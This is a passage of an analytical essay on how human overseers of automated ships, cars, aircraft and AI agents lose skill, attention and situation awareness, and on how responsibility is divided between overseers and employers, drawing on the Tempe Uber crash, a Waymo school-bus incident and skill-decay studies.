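The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has written rules about this for cargo ships that operate autonomously or under remote control. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026. The code is not mandatory. Even if it were, it would not bind the navies planning lean-crewed fleets, because it does not apply to warships.

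Under the Code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, however much the software does. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time. For example, a master might take a ship out of port, leave it with the rest of the crew, and hand command to a colleague ashore for the ocean crossing.

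The Code sets conditions for transferring command to a remote centre, within one, or between two. The incoming master should have enough time, resources and procedures to gain situation awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility. Remote operators should have the same before they take over a watch. The equipment should prevent people in two places from controlling the ship at once, display both ashore and on board which location has control, and keep the ship under control throughout the transfer.

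These rules deal well with who is in charge but are less definite about how much one person can oversee. The chapter on manning sets no minimum time for a handover and no limit on how many uncrewed ships one master may command. A centre that operates several ships needs a separate staffing document for each, and every government concerned must approve its plan for the combined watch. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the original approval. How much one person can oversee therefore depends largely on how strictly the ship's flag state, the country that registers it, judges these plans.

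Under the Code, crew and remote operators who manage the ship should also always be ready to take over its autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Remote operators should hold qualifications at least equal to those of conventional seafarers, show that they can perform their functions, and join emergency drills with any crew on board. But when certificates are renewed, a flag state may count experience in a remote centre as equivalent to time at sea. If the ships run well, much of that experience could be monitoring with hardly any interventions, so an overseer could keep a valid certificate while losing the skills it certifies.

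Governments have some years to find out whether this happens. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) sets out a plan to collect experience with the Code, adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, and bring it into force in January 2032. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) adds that governments will submit data on how they apply the Code, and analysts will use the data to find where the Code needs changing.

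### Responsibility without the means

Naming a master for an autonomous ship settles who holds the duty attached to that role, but not who is liable for an accident, which the IMO MASS Code has no rules on. Nor does it show that the master could have prevented the accident. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz therefore argues that the risk is more precisely a capability gap, in which the master is responsible but lacks the means to act.

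Under international law, for example, a ship's master has a duty to help people in distress at sea. A master in an office can order the ship to turn towards a lifeboat, but this helps little if the survivors can't get aboard. The Code therefore calls for a rescue plan specific to each ship, and for rescue equipment that works safely without a crew. If the owner doesn't provide these, the master still has the legal duty but can't carry it out.

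da Luz finds four requirements in the Code. The master needs accurate information that makes sense, enough time to act on it, and clear lines of authority to everyone else involved. There must also be records good enough for investigators to reconstruct what happened. Under the Code, owners should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of remote operations and automated decisions. This matters for fairness, because without a record nobody can tell an overseer who neglected an alarm from one whose alarm arrived too late.

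Da Luz's list of four requirements should also include current skill. He mentions competence, and the Code has a chapter on training, but the four requirements mostly describe the overseer's circumstances. A master could have perfect information, ten minutes to spare and full authority, and still handle the ship badly after two years of watching it steer itself. Da Luz does recommend testing attempted overrides under time pressure during the trial period, and studying near misses and failed interventions. The tests would reveal a lack of skill as well as bad equipment.

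The idea of a capability gap also makes the older debate easier to apply. People have to agree on a theory of moral responsibility before they can decide whether there is a responsibility gap, but investigators can check for a capability gap by asking what the overseer could see, how much time she had, what she was allowed to do and when she last did it.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

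The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking by a second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the driver take control. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not brake fully just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. These design choices left Vasquez as the main protection against a crash.

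About six seconds before the impact, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console and kept looking there for five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

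The investigators also criticised Uber at length. The company originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record notable events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB regarded this as removing a layer of safety, because the second person might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. The experiments on crews suggest that a second person helps less than one might expect, though Uber's two had different jobs, which should have reduced loafing.

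Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. It therefore knew that drivers' attention wandered, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked video of Vasquez before the crash. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

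The NTSB determines probable cause but does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts and prosecutors reached their own conclusions. Polk (2019), a county attorney who took over the decision because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her letter gives no reasons, so the public can't tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that its conduct was not a crime. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

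Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* (Morrison), her lawyers asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They argued that Uber's safety practices were more to blame than she was and that the jurors should have heard about the NTSB's concerns, according to the Phoenix New Times. A judge denied the motion, ABC15 reported. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023) describes the hearing, at which the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that Uber had left her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was only a matter of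 time.

The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. Police and prosecutors believed she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a work phone on her knee that displayed a messaging program used by Uber staff. If her lawyers were right, her employer's messages were part of the distraction. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial to settle the question.

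Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the NTSB's report, argues that a driver's vigilance was bound to fail after the car had completed the same test route 72 times. He finds it inexplicable that the board recognised this and still named the driver, Vasquez, as the probable cause. His argument is strong if her mind wandered but weaker if she chose to watch a show, because boredom would help explain that choice but not make it unavoidable.

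The crash therefore only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was the only person convicted, and Uber had made her failure more likely and removed the protections that might have made up for it. But unlike the operators Elish had in mind, she had enough control to prevent the death. Lack of practice was not the problem either, since the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors, and Uber's training had included dummies that stepped into the road.

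When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it took precautions it could have taken earlier. It put two people in each car again, added a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers as far as the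 account shows, also passed the bus illegally.

The car had acted correctly before the agent gave it the wrong answer. Companies had told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said that its system can reject an agent's suggestions. Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on such assurances. The agent and the software were each supposed to catch the other's mistakes, yet the wrong answer got through. These two checks are not independent if the software asks for help when it is unsure, because it then has little basis for overruling the reply.

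Markey's office also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation, since the office's criticism was about Waymo's overseas staff and this agent was in Michigan. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw on the screen or how long the agent took to answer. Without those facts, it would be unfair to say whether the agent was careless or had a poor view of the bus. The board had not determined a probable cause when it released this account in March 2026.

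The company's share is easier to assess because the January incident was one of several. In October 2025 federal regulators opened an inquiry into Waymo cars passing school buses, and in December Waymo told them it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The January incident happened after that, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* describes another on 25 March. Whatever the agent did wrong, Waymo knew by January that its cars had trouble with school buses. It also decides how the question appears on the screen, what pictures come with it and whether one person's "No" is enough to send a car past a bus.

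### When skill lapses for want of practice

Neither the driver nor the agent is known to have lost a skill, but the question of who is responsible will come up when an overseer fails because she is out of practice. The argument for blaming her employer is that people can fairly be blamed only for what they were able to do, and the employer controls how much practice she gets. On this argument, when her skill lapses for lack of practice, responsibility moves from her to the employer.

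The opening premise needs an exception, because it is fair to blame an overseer for an inability that she could reasonably have avoided earlier or kept from doing harm. We still blame a drunk driver who can't brake in time, because he could have stayed sober or taken a taxi. An overseer may likewise be at fault if she skipped the drills her employer offered, or accepted a shift that she knew she couldn't handle.

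How much the employer controls practice depends on the work. A reactor operator can't rehearse an emergency on the live reactor, and a master ashore can't take manual control of a cargo ship just to practise. They need a simulator, a colleague to cover the watch, and permission. A programmer who supervises AI agents can at least write code by hand in the evening, though it would be odd for an employer to rely on staff to maintain an essential skill in their free time.

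The conclusion is also too broad, because only blame for the missing skill moves. An overseer who is out of practice still has the duties of her role, so she must call for help or stop the ship if she can. She must also still explain what she did. Legal liability depends on the law, and in Tempe only the driver was convicted. Even blame for the missing skill is not a fixed amount to divide between two parties, so an employer that cancels every drill may deserve severe blame without making an overseer who hid her own decline any less blameworthy.

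An overseer may be the only person in a position to notice that she hesitates over a procedure she once did easily. This gives weight to the argument that professionals have a duty to know their limits and report their own lapses, and that an overseer who says nothing can't pass the blame to her employer. But she can carry out that duty only if she can recognize her lapses. If she hasn't had to intervene for a year, she has had no failures to learn from and may sincerely believe she is as good as ever.

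Reporting can also have bad consequences for staff. Uber encouraged its drivers to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone at the wheel, and no colleague ever reported Vasquez. The rule concerned conduct, so the case is only indirect evidence about lost skill, but people are likely to be just as quiet about losing skill if admitting it could end their careers. In a small team, an honest report also leaves colleagues with extra shifts.

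How blame should be divided between the overseer and her employer depends on what each knew. If she knew she had lost the skill and hid it, she bears much of the blame, even if the employer made it hard for her to be honest. If she reported the loss and her manager kept her on duty, the employer bears nearly all the blame for the missing skill. If neither knew because nobody had tested her, the employer is again mainly at fault, because only the employer could have arranged a test.

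"The employer" is a group of people, so the problem of many hands also arises within it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, observes that large organisations do most of the serious damage in modern society, and that the number of people involved hides who did what. When Herzberg died, Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, handled it as an extra duty. Blaming such a company for a lack of practice may change little if nobody there was ever in charge of it.

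Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, recommends independent investigations of defects in an organisation's structure as well as individual mistakes, and more care in deciding beforehand who is responsible for what. For overseers, this would mean naming a manager who must provide their practice and who can reduce or suspend operations when the overseers don't get it, because without that authority the manager would have a capability gap too.

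## What overseers lose when they stop doing the work

A manager who has to provide practice needs to know when a lack of it is the problem. Drills can restore a lost skill, but they do little for an overseer who was watching the wrong screen, and accident records may not show which of these problems occurred.

### One missed alarm, four explanations

Suppose one person oversees an automated chemical plant at night. At 3:10 a.m. an alarm shows that the flow of cooling water to a reactor has dropped. She does nothing useful until 3:20, and by then a relief valve has opened. The plant's log could look the same after any of four failures:

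- Skill decay is the loss of an ability she once had, through lack of use. She sees the alarm at once, but she can no longer work out whether a pump has failed or a valve has stuck. Two years ago she could have.
- Loss of situation awareness means that she doesn't know what the plant is doing now. She can diagnose pumps perfectly well, but she has spent the past hour on another unit and missed the software's switch to the backup pump. She waits for a backup that is already running.
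- Automation bias leads her to trust the software when it is wrong. It labels the alarm a faulty sensor, and she accepts this even though a second gauge on her screen also shows a low flow.
- Fading attention means that she hardly takes in the alarm at all. Nothing has happened for hours and her mind is elsewhere.

Gan and Gan distinguish the expert who has lost track of events, the reviewer who defers to the machine, and the reviewer whose competence has declined. The remedy for declining skill is practice at diagnosing faults. An overseer who has lost track of the plant needs a display of recent changes or a colleague to brief her. Practice is a doubtful remedy for automation bias, the tendency to defer to the machine, since professional aircrews in Mosier's experiment stayed biased despite training. It may help more to show the overseer the gauges before she sees the software's conclusion.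 Overseers whose attention fades need shorter watches or more to do during them.

Her employer could find out which kind of failure it was by giving her a similar fault in a simulator. The instructor would brief her on the state of the plant, warn her to expect a fault, and switch off the diagnostic software. If she still can't find the fault, she lacks the skill. If she finds it easily, the instructor can bring back the wrong label, the hour of distractions or the long quiet shift, one at a time, to see which makes her fail.

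Failing a simulator test doesn't prove that an overseer's skill has decayed, because she may never have had it. To show decay, her employer needs an earlier test that she passed, and few of the studies of working professionals include an earlier test.

### How fast unused skills fade

Laboratory studies do have an earlier test. Psychologists train people, test them, keep them away from the task and test them again. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 such results from more than 50 articles. They expressed each loss as an effect size:

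d = (average score at the later test − average score just after training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If newly trained people average 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, a d of −1 means their average has dropped to 70. After discarding 11 extreme results, Arthur and colleagues found an average d of −0.95 across all lengths of time.

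Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis using only skills that involve physical movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. This comparison included only research published by 1998. The table shows the average d for each length of time without practice, with the number of results in brackets.

| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Accuracy in movement skills (Tatel) |
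|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Neither column falls steadily because each row pools different experiments on different tasks, so the table isn't evidence that people regain skill in the second month. The columns differ most clearly in the first week, when people kept nearly all their accuracy at movement skills but lost a full standard deviation across the wider mix of skills, some of which also depend on factual knowledge.

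Arthur and colleagues' abstract gives the loss after a year as 1.4 standard deviations (d = −1.4), slightly more than their results table does, and either figure rests on only three results. They describe the loss confusingly as people performing "at less than 92% of their performance level", which makes it sound mild. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.4 means that about 92% of newly trained people score higher than the average person does after a year. A large d can still reflect a small practical loss, because when trainers bring everyone to the same standard, scores vary little and a small drop in points produces a large d.

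How much skill people lose depends a good deal on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average d of −1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and −0.75 for physical ones. The average was −1.00 when researchers scored accuracy and −0.32 when they scored speed. This is bad news for overseers, because their hardest work is diagnosis, which is cognitive and usually has to be accurate. However, these averages combine studies with different gaps before retesting, so some of the difference could arise because researchers waited longer to retest certain tasks.

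Conditions at the later test may matter even more. The average d was −0.94 when they matched the conditions of training and −2.07 when they differed. The larger figure comes from only four results, so it is only weak evidence, but it is relevant to overseers because real emergencies will seldom resemble their classroom training.

Arthur and colleagues also expected people to remember a task better if they had overlearned it, meaning they kept practising after first getting it right. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a task without error, five more amount to 50% overlearning. The extra practice should make the response more automatic, so it takes less concentration later. The analysis found almost no benefit, but only 30 results included any information on overlearning, and the amounts varied little. An earlier meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues had found a moderate benefit.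 Thorough initial training probably slows decay, though by how much is unclear.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), by Tatel and Ackerman, is the newest large analysis, drawing on 1,344 results from 457 reports. It grew out of Tatel's dissertation and also covers skills with a physical component. It treats time as continuous instead of sorting it into bands, and estimates that people lose 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy and 0.06 of speed with each month of disuse. Over a year, the loss of accuracy is about one standard deviation. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

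This estimate is a weak basis for scheduling a drill every six months, because it describes people who stopped using a skill soon after learning it. Specialists with twenty years of experience may keep their skills longer. The estimate also leaves out purely mental tasks, and Arthur and colleagues found that skill at those fades faster. There is much less evidence about long gaps than short ones. In Tatel's dissertation, 44% of the gaps between training and retest were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year.

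Tatel also warns that people relearn during a retest, so an average over several attempts can hide how badly the first one went. This matters for overseers because they may get only one attempt in an emergency.

Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, considered only research relevant to workplaces. It pooled 111 results and found a smaller average loss, 0.38, with no clear linear relationship to the length of disuse. It is well established that skills decline without use, but nobody can work out from these averages how long overseers can safely go between drills.

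### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are closer to overseers than the people in most of these experiments are. They sit at the controls every week, but the autopilot does much of what they once did by hand.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the past year. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. The researchers varied how much of the automation the pilots could use. A colleague in the other seat carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

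The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 2% of cases with full automation and 10% when flying by hand, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids off. Pilots sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. In the missed approach, they missed 38% of their speed targets when they steered by hand while following the computer's guidance, but only 6% when they flew without that guidance.

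The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had trained in the older method, which uses radio beacons, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Seven were at least two nautical miles out at the point where they should have begun the missed approach, three descended below the permitted minimum height, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

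Casner and colleagues then gave the pilots faulty instruments, having secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such faults.

| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
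| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they often didn't take the right action in time. During the airspeed fault, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

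During the flights, a researcher asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time with neither the autopilot nor the computer's guidance. Because the same pilots flew in both conditions, this is good evidence that automation lets attention wander.

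The effect of wandering attention on skill is harder to determine. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who habitually stop following the automation may lose the skills it replaces. But distraction during the test could also cause more mistakes in pilots whose skills are intact. The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they can't separate skill decay from fading attention. With 16 volunteers, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

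Two larger studies compared pilots who had practised recently with those who had not. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. They had to fly an approach and then abandon the landing with one engine out, in a crosswind, and without autopilot, computer guidance or automatic throttle. An examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weaker than the airline wanted. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed with the first on 15. None of the weaker pilots had failed the licence check they took just before the exercise.

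Pilots who had flown more by hand in recent weeks controlled the aircraft more smoothly and kept closer to the right airspeed on the approach. Total career flying hours had little relation to how well a pilot flew. In the month before the test, the average pilot had flown three approaches by hand, and some had flown none.

In Ebbatson's study, 77% of the pilots said that flying highly automated aircraft had worn down their manual skill. This is some evidence against the worry that people can't tell when their skill has faded. But the pilots answered shortly after a difficult hand-flying exercise, and some of them may have discovered the decline during it.

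*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach using only basic instruments. It compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and spend long stretches on autopilot, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did.

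This appears to contradict Casner and colleagues, who found hand-flying largely intact, but the studies set different standards. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot strayed far, for example by more than 300 feet. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged even small deviations, and Ebbatson also recorded how roughly pilots moved the controls. A skill can decline and still be good enough for ordinary flying, but it may not be good enough with an engine out, which Ebbatson's exercise tested better.

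Hand-flying and thinking are partly linked. The experts Ebbatson interviewed described predicting how the aircraft would respond and acting ahead of it, which left them free to think about other things. A pilot whose predictions have become less accurate may have to correct the aircraft constantly, which looks like poor manual skill.

Neither Ebbatson nor Haslbeck and Hoermann assigned pilots at random to practise or not. Some of Ebbatson's pilots may have flown by hand more often because they were good at it and enjoyed it. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in fatigue, age or the aircraft they fly. Haslbeck and Hoermann chose their pilots at random, which makes a sample more representative but doesn't remove these differences between the groups.

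Other evidence on pilots is mixed. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, but had no earlier test to compare it with. Puentes, in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, compared voluntary reports of unstable landing approaches by pilots of traditional and highly automated aircraft, and found no significant difference. This result deserves some weight, but voluntary reports are a crude measure because they depend on what pilots choose to report and come from ordinary flights, on which an out-of-practice pilot can usually turn the automation back on.

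### The colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced software to point out adenomas. Gan and Gan report that Budzyń's team compared examinations done without the software before and after it was introduced. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

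The figures measure how well people do the job unaided after getting used to help, which is what an employer would want to know about a fallback. Deference to the software can't explain these figures, because the software wasn't giving doctors a verdict during the examinations.

Gan and Gan point out that an observational study like this can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, in the mix of patients or in other conditions. The patients later examined without the software might have been less likely to have adenomas, particularly if doctors used the software for the patients who worried them most. If the clinics had become busier, doctors might have hurried. Or they might have got used to the software drawing their eyes to the right spot and searched less carefully without it. That would be a failure of attention, which a few weeks of unaided work might correct.

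In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) cite the study as their example of deskilling, which they define as regression through disuse. Disuse is a plausible cause, but the study didn't isolate it.

A stronger study would show each doctor the same set of recorded examinations before the software arrives and again some months later, which would remove differences between patients. Randomly chosen clinics would get the software later than others, so researchers could allow for anything else that changed in the meantime. If doctors in the clinics with the software got worse at finding adenomas unaided while the others didn't, the software would be the likely cause. To tell lost skill from lost effort, the researchers could tell the doctors they were being tested and see whether the gap closed.

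### The accounting firm

The researchers in these studies were looking for a loss of skill, but an organisation that isn't looking may discover one much later. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. Their loss of skill became visible only once the software was gone. Until then the firm kept producing accounts, so the staff and their managers had little reason to suspect it.

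A case study of one firm can't show how common this is or how quickly it happens, and it has no earlier test of each accountant's skill. Part of such a gap may also come from people who joined after the automation and never learned the work. But the case does show why good results are poor evidence of a skill reserve, which is what an organisation's staff can do unaided when its automation fails. While the software works, the quality of the accounts depends on both the software and the staff, so good accounts don't show how well the staff could do the work alone.

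Similarly, the weaker of Ebbatson's pilots had just passed a licence check. A regular test can miss a loss of skill if it doesn't cover the skill that has faded, or if its standard is low enough for a rusty person to meet.

### People who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that much the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents. Their position paper reports no new experiments and draws on several kinds of evidence that need separating.

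In some of the research it cites, people judging AI systems' answers took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Early research on essay writing also found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who used a language model. The findings on fluency and citations are good evidence of over-reliance, but they don't show that people have become worse at judging. The brain measurements are even less direct evidence of lost skill, since they don't show whether a person could still spot a bad argument unaided.

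Other evidence comes from what software developers say about their own work. Some complain of having to "babysit the outputs", and one describes being in the loop as stultifying. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and become so distant from the code that even simple faults are hard to fix. According to Gan and Gan, several of these observations come from interviews. Developers know their work well, so their accounts are useful for finding where oversight goes wrong. But a developer who finds a fault hard to fix may not know whether she has lost skill or never read that code.

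Most of this evidence shows fading attention (approving requests without reading them), automation bias (trusting the agent's plan) or loss of situation awareness (being distant from the code), rather than skill decay. All three can appear on the first afternoon with a new agent, long before anyone could forget how to program. Mitchell and colleagues claim that oversight degrades the overseer. The evidence supports this well if it means that people oversee badly while using these tools, but much less if it means that they become less able to work without them.

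The distinction affects which remedy an employer should choose. A developer who approves too much because she gets 200 requests a day needs fewer requests, and a programming course won't help her. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both interfaces that help people track what an agent is doing and measures to preserve their skills.

They also raise the possibility of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. If tired overseers approve poor work and developers train on those approvals, later systems may learn that poor work is acceptable. Any of the four failures could start such a loop, which would affect people who had never used the original system.

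### Does watching count as use?

The argument for deliberate practice depends on skill fading without use. Laboratory evidence for this is strong in people who stop doing a task altogether. But an overseer still watches the machine do the task every day, and if watching maintained her skill, she would need much less practice.

Casner and colleagues considered whether pilots might preserve their ability to navigate by checking the flight computer's work, as they are supposed to do, for example by making a rough calculation or consulting a chart. The pilots who kept their minds on the flight did make fewer errors. But all 16 pilots had flown hundreds of hours in the past year while the computer navigated, and 15 of them still made significant errors without it. Ordinary watching clearly wasn't enough to preserve that skill. More active checking might be, though Casner and colleagues doubted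 how far people can be made to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

Overseers who stop doing the work lose skill at their hardest tasks, such as diagnosing a fault and keeping track of a changing situation. Their well-learned physical control becomes less precise but often stays usable. How quickly experienced overseers decline is largely unknown, because the best estimates of speed come from people who stopped soon after learning a task, and the best studies of experienced professionals tested them only once.

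To find out what overseers lose, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. Ebbatson proposed testing pilots repeatedly as they move from manual to highly automated aircraft, and Gan and Gan propose linking records of what people do at work to repeated tests of what they can do unaided. An employer about to automate a job could start such a record cheaply by testing its specialists while they still do the work themselves, because their original skill can't be measured after the job is automated.

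## Why a small group of experts gets too little practice

Even an employer that tests its overseers and finds their skills declining may struggle to give them enough practice. Real interventions provide some practice, but a reliable system needs few. Suppose an autonomous operation needs 12 interventions a year and one person handles each. On average, each overseer would handle about one every two years in a group of 25, or two a year in a group of six.

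Some overseers will, by chance, get less practice than these averages. If interventions fall at random, about 61% of the larger group will handle none in a given year, compared with 11% of the smaller one. Interventions also differ from one another. If there are four equally common kinds, an overseer in the group of six will handle each kind once every two years on average, and one in the group of 25 about once every eight.

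This is a reason for the employer to keep the group small. But each person in a small group does more of the work, and losing one does more harm. If one of six people covering a single seat around the clock resigns, the group loses a sixth of its staff but more than half of the hours it had left for practice, holidays and illness. The other five will each handle more interventions and have less time to learn from them. If the person who left was the only one who had dealt with a certain kind of fault, the group also loses all its experience of that fault.

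### Paramedics and cardiac arrests

Ambulance services face the same choice, although not because of automation. Paramedics seldom treat cardiac arrests. Dyson, Bray and colleagues (2015), in *Paramedic exposure to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest is rare and declining in Victoria*, linked ten years of Australian ambulance records to the employment records of 5,673 paramedics. The typical paramedic attended 1.4 attempted resuscitations a year, and the average fell from 2.8 in 2003 to 2.1 in 2012. A paramedic might wait up to 12.5 years to treat a child in cardiac arrest.

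In *Paramedic Out-of-hospital Cardiac Arrest Case Volume*, Tuttle and Hubble (2018) tested whether paramedics' recent experience matters to patients, using the cases of 6,405 adults in North Carolina. Of these patients, 49% regained a pulse before reaching hospital. The odds were 21% higher when the lead paramedic had attended at least 15 arrests in the previous five years. Tuttle and Hubble describe these patients as 21% more likely to regain a pulse, which overstates the benefit, because a 21% rise in the odds here raises the chance by only about five percentage points. They also chose the threshold of 15 after seeing the benefit level off there in the same data, which may exaggerate the benefit.

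It isn't clear what the experienced paramedics did better. They were about 40 seconds faster to give the first dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, but no faster at anything else the study timed. Perhaps some of them worked in busy places where patients do better for other reasons. Still, the finding fits Australian research that Tuttle and Hubble cite, in which patients survived more often if their paramedics had treated many cardiac arrests in the past three years, while the paramedics' total years of service made no difference. Airline pilots show much the same pattern, with recent practice mattering more than a long career.

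Some ambulance services send a small team of specialists to every cardiac arrest so that a few people get plenty of experience. When these specialists leave, their replacements have seen hardly any arrests because the specialists handled them all. Tuttle and Hubble found no published evidence on whether the approach works. A company that sends every difficult intervention to its two best overseers runs the same risk.

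### The same people have to teach

In a small group, the people who need practice are often the only ones qualified to provide it. An hour in a simulator can take three hours of expert time, because one person practises, another sets the faults and gives feedback, and a third monitors the real system. If six overseers each practise for four hours a month, their 24 hours of practice can take 72 expert hours. This time is expensive because scarce specialists command high pay and have urgent work waiting. An organisation with 25 overseers can hire a full-time instructor and spread the cost.

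A group of six also has to find an examiner. If the examiner is a colleague, failing someone means taking on that person's shifts, which is a reason to be lenient.

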